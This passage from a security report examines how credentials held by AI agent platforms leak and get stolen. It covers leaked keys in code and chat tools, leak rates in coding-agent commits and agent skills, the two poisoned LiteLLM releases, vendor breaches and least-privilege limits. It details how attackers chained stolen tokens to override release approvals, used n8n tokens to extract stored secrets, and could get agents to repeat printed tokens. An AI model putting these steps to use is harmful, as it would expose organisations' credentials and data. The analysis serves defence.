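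Sources differ on whether the attacks are linked to Qilin, a criminal group that encrypts companies' data and demands a ransom. CybelAngel's *Top 7 Things to Know About the LiteLLM CVE-2026-42271 Exploit* reports that the flaw's entry in CISA's KEV catalogue, added on 9 June 2026, links it to Qilin. Wiz mentions unnamed outside researchers who made the same connection, while Rescana attributes the attacks to no specific group. The catalogue normally records whether a flaw has been used in ransomware attacks but doesn't name the attackers, so the entry is weak support for CybelAngel's claim. CybelAngel also argues that a gateway would suit Qilin's methods, but that only makes Qilin a plausible suspect.

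The first reported attacks on n8n's expression flaw came from Zerobot, a network of hijacked devices that the internet company Akamai observed in January. This identifies the malware but not its operators. Cohen and Fogel trace the marketplace for model access to someone called "Hecker", because its administration page displays that name. This is good evidence for the alias but doesn't identify the person. They also found that the marketplace shares name servers with another service, but those belong to Cloudflare, which provides them to many unrelated websites.

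Microsoft does not attribute the three intrusions to anyone. It notes that some of the attackers' code was orderly and well commented, as AI-written code often is, but draws no conclusion about who wrote it.

### Measuring real losses

None of these studies gives the yearly probability that an attacker steals the credentials from a working platform, which is *q* in the earlier comparison of one platform with ten applications. Decoys record attempts, not losses, and companies that investigate break-ins see only the victims who noticed they had been attacked.

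Decoy credentials on real platforms would give a better estimate of how often attackers steal credentials. A decoy AWS key alerted one customer to the CircleCI breach, and a neutral body could test the same method on a random sample of companies. Each company would store one worthless key on its agent platform, connect it to no workflow, and record whether anyone tried to use it within a year. If thieves tried 20 out of 1,000 keys, the yearly rate of attempted use would probably be between 1.3% and 3.1%. The rate of theft would be somewhat higher, because some thieves never try the keys they take. The experiment would also miss attackers who use a credential through the platform without copying it.

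Model providers can best measure the money lost, because they know which customers have reported stolen keys and how much was charged to each key before it was cancelled. They could publish the totals. A company can look for its own losses, as Clark recommends, by checking its provider's bills for requests from unfamiliar addresses. That check misses requests that attackers send through the company's own gateway, since those reach the provider from the usual address. To find them, the company has to compare the gateway's log with the work its staff and agents were doing.

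## Credentials leaked in code, configuration files and chat tools

If somebody publishes a key to a platform, an attacker can use it instead of breaking in. Suppose the shop's employee copies the builder's API key into a script, puts the script on GitHub, a site where developers share code, and pastes the customer database's password into a chat message to a colleague. The shop now has two more copies of its credentials to protect and may not know about either. This spread of copies is called secrets sprawl. A central store doesn't prevent it, because staff can still copy keys out.

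### How scanners find and test credentials

Many issuers give their keys a recognisable form, such as a fixed prefix followed by a set number of characters, so a scanner can search billions of lines of code for them. Passwords have no fixed form, so scanners look for strings that seem random and then examine the surrounding text. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026), the largest count of leaked credentials, calls the first kind "specific" secrets and the second "generic". The company also uses a machine-learning filter to remove harmless strings that look like secrets.

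A match doesn't show that the credential works, so the scanner sends the issuer a harmless request, such as asking which account the key belongs to, and sees whether the issuer accepts it. In *Keys on Doormats*, Demir, Vekaria and colleagues (2026) searched about 10 million websites for keys to 14 services and found roughly 2 million candidates, of which 1,748 worked. One broad pattern for GitHub tokens produced 1.9 million of the candidates, mostly tracking codes and similar strings that had never been keys. Telegram's tokens have a much more distinctive form, and 85% of the Telegram candidates worked. The number of unchecked matches therefore depends heavily on the patterns a scanner uses.

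A failed check is also ambiguous, because the issuer may have cancelled the key or the string may never have been a key. Outside scanners can't test some credentials at all, such as the password for a database that accepts connections only from the shop's own network. GitGuardian warns that a company that fixed only confirmed leaks would miss 46% of the leaks that GitGuardian's own risk score rates as critical. It also estimates that about 10% of working credentials give access to nothing important.

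### GitGuardian's count for 2025

The GitGuardian survey mentioned earlier counted 28.65 million new secrets in 2025 in public GitHub commits, which are saved sets of changes to a project's files. That was 34% more than in 2024. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) calls GitGuardian's previous annual figure "a vendor measurement, not a census", because it depends on the company's detection patterns, its definition of a secret and how it treats duplicates.

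GitGuardian originally reported 23.77 million secrets for 2024, but it has since improved its filter and recounted earlier years. The 34% rise implies a revised 2024 total of about 21.4 million. Recounting was the right choice, because a comparison with the old total would have shown a rise of only 20.5% and mixed real growth with the effect of a stricter filter.

GitHub also grew quickly in 2025. The 2024 totals for secrets and commits below follow from GitGuardian's growth rates.

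| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| New secrets in public commits | About 21.4 million | 28.65 million | +34% |
| Public commits | About 1.36 billion | 1.94 billion | +42.7% |
| Secrets per 1,000 commits | 15.7 | 14.8 | −6% |
| Active developers | 17.1 million | 22.8 million | +33.2% |
| Secrets per active developer | 1.25 | 1.26 | About +1% |

Leaks per commit fell by about 6%, so the total rose because people published more code. GitGuardian finds that secrets per repository (a project's store of code) have stayed stable. It partly credits GitHub's push protection, which blocks some recognisable keys before they become public. Thieves still had about 7 million more new secrets to find than in 2024.

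Keys for AI services don't follow this pattern. GitGuardian counted 1,275,105 of them, up 81%, or about 27% more per commit. Better detection may explain some of the rise. The company added 105 detectors in 2025, many of them for AI services, and says they identify keys it might previously have classed as generic. It is unclear whether the company also applied these detectors to 2024 in its recount.

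The growth rates for individual services are less reliable. In a separate article, GitGuardian reports that leaks of keys for Dify and Coze, two platforms for building agents, rose by 570% and 500%, but gives no totals for either. For the search service Brave, the same article reports a rise of 135%, while the annual report gives 1,255%.

### Whether coding agents leak more

According to GitGuardian, 3.2% of commits made with the coding agent Claude Code leaked a credential in 2025, compared with 1.5% of all public commits. GitGuardian identified Claude Code commits by a line in their descriptions that names Claude as co-author. The 1.5% figure includes commits made with other assistants and any Claude Code commits that lack this line.

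The 3.2% is hard to reconcile with GitGuardian's monthly figures. In those figures, Claude Code commits leaked more secrets than commits without AI in the middle of the year, peaking at 31 per 1,000 commits in August, but fell to about the same rate by December, at 13 per 1,000. If 3.2% of the year's Claude Code commits each leaked at least one secret, the yearly average would be at least 32 per 1,000, higher than the August peak. GitGuardian doesn't explain the difference and may have used different counting rules.

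The size of the commits could explain much of the gap. From April, Claude Code commits averaged about twice as many lines as others. If every line has the same small chance of containing a credential, a commit with twice the lines has nearly twice the chance of leaking one, even if the agent is no more careless than a person. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) found a similar difference for another agent, OpenHands. Its commits added a median of 52 lines, against 28 for people's commits in the same projects, although that sample had only 99 commits. GitGuardian reports that the difference in length had also evened out by the end of the year. It links the fall in leaks to the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in late September, but the fall seems to have begun before then.

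The people and projects also differ. Coding agents let beginners publish software, and beginners may not know how to store a key safely. An application that connects to several AI services needs more keys than a sorting library does. GitGuardian cautions against blaming the gap simply on the tool, since a person still decides what to publish.

*Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) compared pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code, from AI agents and people. Code that looked like a credential written directly into the program appeared in 0.9% of agents' pull requests and 2.2% of people's. Claude Code's rate was again higher, at 3.3%, but that is only eight of 241 pull requests, and its typical pull request changed 495 lines, compared with 52 for a person's. OpenAI's Codex and Cursor each had a rate of 0.5%. Kraishan matched patterns without testing any keys, and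 studied only projects with more than 100 stars, whose contributors may be more careful than GitHub users in general. Even so, the results make it hard to defend a general claim that AI-assisted code leaks credentials twice as much.

### MCP servers and agent skills

MCP servers, the programs that connect agents to outside tools, often need a key for the service behind them. GitGuardian found 24,008 different secrets in MCP configuration files on public GitHub in 2025 and confirmed that 2,117 of them (8.8%) worked at the time. It partly blames official setup guides, some of which tell users to put a key directly into a file that they may later publish. Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025) reports that many MCP tools stored long-term keys in plain text on users' own computers, often in files that any account on the machine could read.

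Published MCP servers contain far fewer leaks. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, scanned the code of 14,353 servers from the official MCP registry and flagged 99 of them, or 0.69%, for handling secrets insecurely. A manual check of 42 such findings confirmed only 16, which lowers the estimate to 0.26%, or about 38 servers. GitGuardian's larger number comes from configuration files anywhere on public GitHub, which suggests that people who set up MCP servers leak keys more often than those who write them. However, *MCP Does Not Stand for Misuse Cryptography Protocol* (2025) describes a spreadsheet server whose code contained a working key for Google's Gemini models.

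Fixed keys remain common partly because many servers offer no better way to sign in. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026) examined 7,973 live servers and found that 29% relied on fixed tokens or API keys. Another 30% used OAuth, the usual standard for delegated access, and about 41% required no credential. In 2025, Astrix, which sells security for such credentials, put fixed keys at 53% and OAuth at 8.5%. The academic study covers only servers accessed over the internet, which may explain some of the difference.

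Agent skills are another source of leaks. A skill is a package of written instructions, often with scripts, that an agent can use for a particular task. For *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026), Chen, Zhang and colleagues took a random sample of 17,022 skills from the SkillsMP marketplace. They ran the suspicious ones in a sandbox with fake credentials and reviewed the results by hand. They concluded that 520 skills, or 3.1%, leaked credentials, and that 83 of those skills were built to do so.

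Only 107 of the 520 affected skills contained hardcoded credentials. Most of the others could expose the credentials of whoever installed the skill, usually because the developer had left in a line that printed a token for testing. In an ordinary program, that line might only show the token on the developer's own screen, but an agent's software passes the output to the model, and somebody may later get the agent to repeat it. Chen and colleagues call 89.6% of the affected skills exploitable because they leaked something while running, which doesn't mean that anyone had stolen a real key.

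They also found signs of AI assistance in the commit messages of 72% of the skills with hardcoded credentials. They give no comparable figure for skills without hardcoded credentials, so this doesn't show that AI caused the leaks. People who write skills for agents probably use coding agents often anyway.

Model hubs, where developers publish AI models and small applications built on them, have similar leaks. *Your Space is My Zone* (2026) found hundreds of private keys and service tokens in these applications. Several applications could contain the same token because their developers had started from the same container image, a program packaged with all the files it needs. Another 138 applications logged credentials, such as OpenAI keys that users had entered, so a user's key could leak from someone else's application.

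*Agents in the Wild* (2026) found 572 strings resembling API keys in posts and comments by 101 agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The researchers identified the strings by matching patterns and don't report testing them, so some may be examples or made up.

### Outside public code

GitGuardian found at least one secret in 32.2% of internal repositories, compared with 5.6% of public ones, so an intruder who gets into a company's code is likely to find credentials. GitGuardian thinks developers are less careful when they expect no outsider to look. That is plausible, but the figures don't isolate the effect of privacy, because the two groups of repositories also differ in other ways. Company software usually connects to more services than a student's exercise, and the internal repositories presumably belong to organisations that had hired GitGuardian to scan them.

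Employees also share credentials in chat and office tools such as Slack, Jira and Confluence, often while trying to fix something urgently. In 2025, 68% of the incidents GitGuardian recorded inside organisations occurred only in code, 28% only in such tools and 4% in both. A company that scans only its code would miss the 28%. GitGuardian rated 56.7% of the incidents outside code as critical, compared with 43.7% of those in code. An agent with permission to search the shop's chat history could find the database password there even if nobody had connected the agent to the database.

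Container images can spread secrets further, because every copy of an image contains any password left in it. GitGuardian found about 80,000 credentials on GitLab code servers and container registries that companies had left open to the internet, and about 10,000 still worked. Some owners closed their registries within weeks, but in several cases the credentials remained valid.

A key can also first become public when a company builds its website. If the shop added a chat assistant to its site, a build tool might copy the OpenAI key from a private setting into the script that every visitor's browser downloads. Demir and colleagues found 181 working OpenAI keys on 256 websites. Of the exposures they found in scripts, 62% were in files produced by build tools, where scans of source code would generally miss them.

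### Why leaked credentials keep working

In January 2026, GitGuardian retested credentials it had confirmed as valid in 2022 and found that more than 64% still worked. A year earlier the figure had been nearly 70%, so during 2025 owners cancelled fewer than one in ten of those still working. The 64% figure excludes leaked credentials that GitGuardian cannot test or that did not work in 2022. Some of the working credentials probably belong to abandoned projects with nothing left to steal, though a thief could still use a forgotten key to a paid service and leave the owner with the bill.

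Replacing a key is harder when nobody knows where all its copies are. GitGuardian analysed data that malware had collected from 6,943 computers, most of them build servers, and found that each working secret appeared in about eight places on the same machine. If the owner revokes a key and updates only seven of the copies, whatever uses the eighth will stop working, so many teams leave the old key active.

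Demir and colleagues tested whether warning the owners of exposed keys helps. The keys they found had been public for an average of 12 months. They e-mailed the owners and advised them to remove the key from the website and cancel it with its issuer. Within 14 days, the number of exposed keys fell by half, from 1,405 to 706, but the number that still worked fell only 26%, from 1,175 to 865. After almost six months, 660 still worked. Many owners had deleted the key from the page without cancelling it.

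Deletion also fails when people have copied a whole project. Chen and colleagues report that developers fixed 91.6% of the hardcoded credentials in agent skills after a warning, but the credentials survived in more than 50 forks, which are independent copies of the projects that don't receive deletions automatically. Cancelling the credentials would make all those copies harmless.

### Leaked keys to n8n

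GitGuardian's August 2026 study looked for leaked n8n API tokens. According to The Hacker News, a thief also needs to know which server a token belongs to, but people often publish the server's address in the same file. Some of these files were Claude Code settings files, which can record approved commands containing the address and token. GitGuardian collected tokens found in public commits since April 2025 and sent each server a request that changed nothing.

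| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Different n8n API tokens | 4,576 |
| Server addresses (hostnames) published with them | 1,255 |
| Servers that could be reached | 896 |
| Servers that accepted at least one leaked token | 321 |

The 321 servers are 36% of those GitGuardian could reach and 26% of all the addresses. These percentages count servers, not tokens. Each n8n token belongs to one server, so at least 321 tokens, or 7%, worked. GitGuardian also tested 372 of n8n's separate MCP tokens, which let AI assistants call workflows, and only seven, about 2%, worked. It doesn't explain why so few worked.

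Many of the leaked tokens had no expiry date, which probably explains why many still worked. In February 2025, n8n began giving new API tokens a 30-day life by default, but this didn't change existing tokens. An old token with no expiry date works until somebody deletes it.

To find out what a thief could do with a stolen token, GitGuardian set up a fully updated n8n server with some deliberately insecure workflows. Using a sufficiently privileged token for the server, the researchers read a GitHub token hardcoded in a workflow and rows of personal data from a table. They also used a stored OpenAI credential without seeing it, and then obtained the credential itself. All of this required only permission to create and run workflows, not a software flaw. Deleting the test workflow also removed its record from n8n, so a victim might find little evidence there.

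GitGuardian did not try these techniques on other people's servers, so the test does not show that credentials could have been taken from all 321 servers. A token's permissions also depend on its owner's role, though GitGuardian says that many of the leaked tokens appeared to belong to owners or administrators, who have the most access. In a separate article, it says that a privileged token could also be used to obtain the encryption key and the database of stored credentials on servers not patched for CVE-2026-25053, a flaw in n8n's Git block. n8n fixed that flaw in versions 1.123.10 and 2.5.0.

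Encryption keys also leak. n8n used to publish an identifier derived from each server's encryption key, and GitGuardian could read it on 4,398 servers. GitGuardian compared these identifiers with weak encryption keys already exposed on GitHub and found 129 matches. On the matching servers, encryption would no longer protect a stolen backup. n8n has not published the identifier in the same form since version 2.25.6.

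GitGuardian contacted three hosting providers, which had about 100 affected servers between them, and four individual companies about the leaked tokens. One provider and three of the companies did not reply. The fourth company cancelled its token immediately and paid GitGuardian a $1,200 reward. n8n received separate reports about its software. It said it knew of the problems and planned to address them, then closed the reports. When GitGuardian published the study, it had not confirmed that n8n had released the fixes.

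## Breaches that arrive through a supplier

A company that stores its keys carefully and publishes none of them can still lose them through a supplier. This could happen to the shop in three ways. A routine update of its gateway could contain malware. If the shop rented its low-code builder instead of installing it, a thief could break into the vendor's servers and copy many customers' credentials at once. If an employee let an outside assistant read the support mailbox, a thief could steal the mailbox token from the company that runs the assistant.

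Malware in an update runs on the shop's own machines, so the shop can search for traces of it and can sometimes avoid it by delaying the update. But the shop can't inspect the servers of a vendor or an outside assistant, so it will usually learn of a theft there only when somebody tells it or misuses a credential.

### The poisoned scanner of March 2026

Most Python software comes from the Python Package Index (PyPI), a public store from which developers' computers and build servers download packages automatically. LiteLLM is on PyPI because it is a library as well as a gateway, and many other programs use it to call models. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) puts LiteLLM's normal traffic at 15–20 million installations a week.

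On 24 March 2026, attackers uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, directly to PyPI. According to Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM*, attackers had already tampered with Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM ran on its build servers, and used it to steal LiteLLM's credentials for publishing on PyPI. Dholakia and Jaffer, who wrote while LiteLLM was still investigating, say only that they believe Trivy was the origin. The attackers did not change LiteLLM's source code on GitHub, so reviewing it would not have revealed the attack.

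The malware searched each machine for cloud credentials, database passwords, environment variables and the keys that administrators use to log in to servers, then sent them to an address that resembled one of LiteLLM's own. Some victims had never chosen to install LiteLLM. Dholakia and Jaffer warn that agent frameworks and MCP servers could have installed it as a component.

Accounts differ on how long the packages were available. LiteLLM says about 40 minutes, and *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) repeats that figure. PyPI measured two hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, and Snyk's timeline implies about three hours. PyPI carried out the quarantine, and its count of more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions also supports the longer period. Over 40 minutes, that would be nearly 3,000 downloads a minute, but all versions of LiteLLM together normally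 average only 1,500 to 2,000. Over PyPI's longer period, it comes to about 780 a minute, and PyPI infers that 40–50% of installations were automatically taking the newest version. A company that searched its records for only the 40 minutes LiteLLM reported could therefore have missed an infection. LiteLLM itself advised checking everything installed between 10:39 and 16:00 UTC, by which time it had worked with PyPI to delete the packages.

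The 119,000 downloads don't correspond to 119,000 victims, because a build server may download the same package again for every build. LiteLLM's hosted service was unaffected, and so was its official container image, which the company builds from a fixed list of exact versions.

In August, CloudSEK (2026), which sells monitoring for leaked data, announced that the LiteLLM incident may have affected more than 2,500 organisations and about 434,000 software pipelines, the automated systems that build and release programs. It published the organisations' names but cautioned that being listed doesn't prove an organisation was breached. SOCRadar's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026), from another seller of such monitoring, describes the 434,000 as captured files, and one pipeline can produce many files. SOCRadar also found that 95% of the organisations were exposed before the malicious LiteLLM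 versions appeared. Those versions came out at the end of five days of collection, which would have begun around the time of the attack on Trivy.

If SOCRadar's finding is right, only about 125 of the 2,500 organisations in CloudSEK's headline were first exposed once the LiteLLM release was online, although some of the others may have installed it too. Most of the organisations probably lost data through Trivy or another part of the same campaign. Trend Micro likewise treats AI infrastructure as valuable collateral in such attacks, and the attackers in the March campaign did not need to be interested in model gateways.

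### The administrator key that nobody revoked

LiteLLM's second compromise, in October, began with its own agent platform. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traces it to a configuration file that LiteLLM put on GitHub by mistake on 27 May. The file contained the administrator key for an installation of the LiteLLM Agent Platform, an experimental tool whose agents proposed changes to code. Staff soon noticed, overwrote the file and listed the exposed keys for revocation, but nobody revoked the administrator key. An attacker used it to enter the tool on 10 October, 136 days after the file went up.

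The agents needed a GitHub token to propose their changes. LiteLLM could have created a separate account with few rights for them, but it had given them a token belonging to the owner of its whole GitHub organisation. The attacker extracted this token and could then do whatever the owner could in all of LiteLLM's repositories. GitHub requires owners to confirm their identity again before some sensitive changes, but it didn't here because it treats this kind of token as having already passed two-factor login.

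The attacker next got LiteLLM's build servers to run jobs that exposed the servers' secrets, including two engineers' GitHub tokens and credentials for other internal systems. Jensen and Wang report that the attacker looked mainly for model provider keys on those systems.

With three people's tokens, the attacker could propose a change as one person and approve it as another. The project that controls LiteLLM's releases had stricter rules, so when the attacker tried to make it fetch code from a malicious repository, the change failed for lack of approval. The attacker then used the owner's token to turn off those rules and made the change.

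The attacker needed one more approval to publish the release. This approval normally had to come from a special account tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office. But LiteLLM had relaxed the rule earlier that week to release fixes more often, so any engineer could now start a release and any other engineer could approve it. The attacker started the release with one stolen token and approved it with another.

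LiteLLM wrote on the day of the attack that the attacker "had to compromise multiple independent security controls". Jensen and Wang's account, published two days later, makes the controls look much less independent. The owner's token was enough to override the restrictions on the release project, and Jensen and Wang acknowledge that it could also have removed the office-device rule. They think the attacker used separate tokens mainly to avoid conspicuous log entries. LiteLLM has since added a warning that some of its first explanations were wrong.

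LiteLLM's repairs after March did not stop the October attack. The project had moved to a new release process, begun signing its container images and adopted PyPI's Trusted Publishers, which replaces a project's stored publishing token with a short-lived one issued to its release process. These changes make it harder for an outsider with a stolen PyPI token to publish a fake version. But this attacker controlled the official process, which built, signed and published the malicious version like any other. A customer who checked the signature would have found it genuine, because a signature shows where a release came from and this one came from LiteLLM.

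### Less than five hours from release to misuse

Version 1.107.0 appeared at about 11:40 UTC on 21 October (4:40 a.m. in California). LiteLLM noticed shortly before 13:00. PyPI's copy was frozen by 13:23, but the container images stayed available until 14:20 because LiteLLM had to wake the people with access to the image registry.

*LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (Cornelißen, 2026) relays an analysis by the security company SafeDep of malware in that LiteLLM release. The malware ran whenever any Python program started on the machine, even one that didn't use LiteLLM. It collected server login keys, cloud credentials, passwords saved in browsers and tokens for AI coding tools. If the machine ran a LiteLLM gateway, the malware also took the providers' keys from the gateway's database. On cloud machines it requested the temporary credentials of the machine's role, so even a company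 that stored no cloud keys there could have its cloud account exposed until those credentials expired.

The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) reports that the malware also installed a backdoor, a hidden way for the attacker to return. If the shop had updated its gateway that afternoon, it would therefore have needed to clean or rebuild the machine before entering new keys. Otherwise the attacker could have copied those too, as happened to the RAGFlow operator. After that, the shop would have had to replace the provider keys and every other credential the gateway's machine could reach. The mailbox token, which the shop's builder holds, would probably have been safe, but only if the builder ran on a different machine and the gateway's machine had no access to the token.

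Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, puts the downloads at about 49,000 and relays Wiz's findings on what happened to the stolen credentials. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, at around 16:10 UTC, the attacker was trying stolen AWS credentials to see which AI models each account could use. The last malicious image had disappeared less than two hours earlier, so even a customer who read LiteLLM's warning immediately had little time to find and replace its keys.

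| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious versions | 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 | 1.107.0 |
| What let the attackers publish | PyPI credentials, probably stolen through Trivy | Control of LiteLLM's own release process |
| Time on PyPI | 2 hours 32 minutes by PyPI's measure | About 1 hour 43 minutes |
| Downloads | More than 119,000 | About 49,000 |
| Official container images | Clean | Malicious for about 2 hours 40 minutes |
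| Attackers | Linked to the group TeamPCP | Unidentified |

The October downloads averaged about 480 a minute, well below the March rate. The drop may mean that more customers had stopped updating automatically, but it is weak evidence because LiteLLM's normal traffic may also have changed.

It is unclear how much harm either release did. By 26 October, no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach linked to version 1.107.0, but that was only five days after the attack, and companies often say nothing about stolen keys unless they have to. It is also unknown whether the same people carried out both attacks. Australian police have charged two men whom they accuse of belonging to TeamPCP, but nobody has publicly tied the group to the October release.

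LiteLLM has continued to change its release process. It replaced its image-signing key on 23 October, and on 15 November it announced that new releases no longer depend on a stored signing key. Thieves now have no long-lived key to copy, though an intruder who controls the release process could presumably still obtain a valid signature. On 23 November LiteLLM announced that Trail of Bits, a security consultancy, had helped it harden the software, with fixes still to come.

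### Whether customers could have avoided the malware

It is debatable whether customers who installed these versions made a mistake. They took an official package from the official source, but many had set their systems to accept whatever version was newest, which PyPI advises against.

PyPI recommends a lock file, which records each package's exact version and a checksum of its contents so that the computer installs only matching files. A lock file made before 24 March would have protected its owner from both malicious releases until somebody updated it. Container images need similar care. Cornelißen reports that in October the general labels "latest" and "main-stable" pointed to malicious images, so a customer could get the malware by restarting a gateway that fetched its image by label.

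PyPI's other suggestion is a waiting period, in which the installer ignores any release published in, say, the last three days. Both of LiteLLM's malicious releases were removed within a few hours, so this would have avoided them. A waiting period only helps if somebody finds the malware before it ends. In March, the first of 13 user reports reached PyPI an hour and 19 minutes after the upload, and some of those reports might have come later if every customer had been waiting. But security companies scan new packages without relying on customers to install them, so waiting periods would probably still work if they became common.

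Waiting to install new releases is risky for a platform with as many flaws as LiteLLM. In April, somebody attacked the flaw in its database query 36 hours after GitHub's main database listed it, and an operator with a three-day wait would still have been running the vulnerable version. PyPI therefore advises operators to exempt security fixes from the wait, as two widely used update tools, Dependabot and Renovate, do by default. The exemption is sensible, but it requires operators to trust whoever labels a release as a security fix.

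Using fewer packages also helps. In May 2026, attackers published malicious versions of more than 170 packages, including the official Python library of the model provider Mistral. LiteLLM sends requests to Mistral directly and doesn't use that library, so it didn't need a lock file or waiting period to avoid the malicious version.

Poisoned releases, like any flaw in shared software, also weaken the case for spreading credentials over many applications. Suppose the ten applications in the earlier comparison all use the same package, and each year there is a 1% chance that they all install a poisoned version. Their chance of losing all 100 keys rises from almost nothing to about 1%. A single platform using the same package would go from 2% to about 3%, making it only about three times as likely to lose everything. Both the 1% and the 2% are invented figures. LiteLLM had two poisoned releases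 within seven months, though it was an unusually attractive target by the second.

### When the host loses the credentials

Customers of a hosted service don't have to install updates, but they depend on the vendor to protect their credentials. The CircleCI breach of 2023 is the best-documented example of that protection failing. In 2026, several companies that host or support AI applications also disclosed breaches.

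Trigger.dev is an agent platform that runs customers' background tasks and AI agents on its servers. On 1 November, its chief technology officer confirmed in *Security Disclosure* (Allam, 2026) that an attacker had gained access to the environment variables of some customer organisations. Trigger.dev had blocked the exploit and e-mailed the owners of the affected accounts with steps to take. The statement doesn't specify how many customers were affected, which flaw the attacker used or how long the attacker had access.

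An environment variable can contain almost any credential, so only each customer knows which of its credentials Trigger.dev lost. One customer may have stored a single test key there, while another may have stored the password to its main database. Each customer would have to go through its own list and get a replacement for every credential from its issuer.

Three days later, Arghire (2026) reported the incident and two others in *AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks*, and wrote that hackers had been stealing AI access tokens to run models at other people's expense. Two more hosting companies, Railway and Zeabur, made disclosures in October and November. Braintrust, whose software tests and monitors AI applications, had disclosed a breach in May.

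These companies sell quite different services. The table's last column lists what customers normally entrust to each kind, which may not be what the attackers took.

| Company | Main service | Agent platform? | Credentials that customers normally entrust to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger.dev | Running background tasks and agents | Yes | Environment variables for those tasks |
| Braintrust | Testing and monitoring AI applications | In part, since it can also pass requests to models | Model providers' keys |
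| Railway, Zeabur and Northflank | Hosting for any kind of application | No | Environment variables for those applications |
| WorkOS | Login and user management for other companies' software | No | Settings and keys that connect the software to its customers' login systems |

Counting all six as breaches of agent platforms would be misleading, but the distinction matters less to a customer that runs an agent platform on a general host. If the shop installed n8n on such a host and supplied n8n's encryption key as an environment variable, a thief who read the host's variables would have that key. The password to n8n's database would often be among those variables too, and with both, the thief might be able to decrypt every credential the shop had stored in n8n. The shop would then have to replace its mailbox token and customer-database password after a breach at a company to which it had never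 knowingly given either.

Customers of WorkOS, an identity service, rely on it to decide who may log in to their software, so a breach there could let an intruder log in too. Replacing model keys would not revoke that access.

The close timing of the autumn disclosures alone isn't enough to establish whether one attacker was responsible or whether the companies shared a weakness. The common motive described in Arghire's summary would fit a single campaign, but stolen access to models is easy to sell, so several unconnected groups could have had the same idea in the same month.

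### Access lent to an outside agent

An attacker can also steal access that an employee has delegated to an outside AI service. In April 2026 Vercel, which hosts websites and web applications, disclosed that an attacker had reached some of its internal systems through Context.ai, which makes AI agents for office work. A Vercel employee had connected a Context.ai product to their Google work account and approved broad permissions. The attacker broke into Context.ai, used the access it held to take over the employee's Google account, and from there got into Vercel.

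Customers can mark the environment variables they store with Vercel as sensitive, and Vercel then doesn't display them again after they are saved. Vercel said that the intruder had accessed variables without this mark and that it had no evidence of access to the others. It told affected customers to replace the exposed credentials. The mark helped against an intruder reading stored settings, but it would help less against one who controlled a running application.

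Context.ai said that Vercel was not a corporate customer, but that at least one Vercel employee had signed up with a work account. Vercel could therefore have checked every supplier it had a contract with and still missed this one. Vercel's own customers had to replace credentials because of one approval by a Vercel employee, and most of them had no reason to know that Context.ai existed.

Attribution of the Vercel breach is disputed. Someone offering the company's data for sale used the name of ShinyHunters, a well-known extortion group, but people associated with the group denied taking part. The seller had an obvious reason to borrow the name, since it could raise the price of the data or frighten Vercel into paying. The denial isn't strong evidence either, because it came from criminals.

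### Broad access that stayed valid

Vercel's case and LiteLLM's October case took different routes, but in both, an agent tool held access that a person had approved and that went far beyond what the tool's task required. LiteLLM's agents needed to propose code changes, but their token could control the whole organisation. In both cases, the access also made an important account's authority available in a less protected place. LiteLLM had guarded its release project carefully, then left the owner's token in an experimental tool.

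The credential in March was narrower, a token for publishing packages, but it too was long-lived. PyPI points out that a thief can keep such a token and use it much later, even if the owner never notices the theft. It also describes how malware in one package collects the publishing tokens of developers who install it, which the attackers then use to put malware in more packages. Malicious versions of a package from Telnyx, a communications company, appeared on PyPI shortly after LiteLLM's and stayed up for three hours and 42 minutes.

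A customer can't revoke a supplier's forgotten key, but it can decide in advance what a breach of that supplier could expose. The shop could write down which of its credentials each supplier can read, who issued them and which workflows would stop if it cancelled them. The Ministry of Justice had no such record when CircleCI was breached, which was one reason its repair took four weeks. After the October release, anyone who started the list when LiteLLM's warning arrived probably hadn't finished it before the attacker began trying the keys.

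## Limiting what an agent's credentials allow

A company can't prevent every theft or prompt injection, but it can limit what a stolen or misused credential allows. The standard rule is least privilege. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) wrote that every program and user should have only the "least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". They wanted to limit the damage from an accident or error, and to leave fewer programs to check when somebody misuses a privilege. The same page, which Levchenko (2017) reproduces for a university course in *CSE 127*, adds that a system should refuse access unless a rule permits it, and should check every access to every object.

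### Five limits on the mail agent

A company can limit which actions a credential allows, which objects they apply to, how long it works, who may receive the results and how much its holder may spend. Suppose the shop has 50,000 customers and uses the riskier version of its mail agent, in which the model searches the mailbox, looks up orders and sends replies without anyone checking them.

| Limit | Rule for the mail agent | What drops out of the blast radius |
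|---|---|---|
| Action | It may read and send mail but not delete it, and read orders but not change them | Destroyed letters and altered orders |
| Object | It may open only the current customer's letters and order | The other 49,999 customers' records, and any account whose password-reset links arrive in the mailbox |
| Duration | It may read an order only while it is answering that customer | Orders from letters it has already answered |
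| Recipient | It may write only to the address on the order | Copies of letters or records sent to outsiders |
| Amount spent | It may spend $20 a day on models | Larger bills |

Limiting which objects the agent can access reduces the harm most here, because it cuts the number of records one malicious letter could expose from 50,000 to one. The recipient limit must then allow replies only to the customer whose record the agent can read. If the agent could reply to whoever wrote the letter, a stranger could quote another customer's order number and receive that customer's details. Limiting how long the token lasts helps least, because the workflow runs day and night and a thief would nearly always find a working token. It would help much more for a report that runs once a month.

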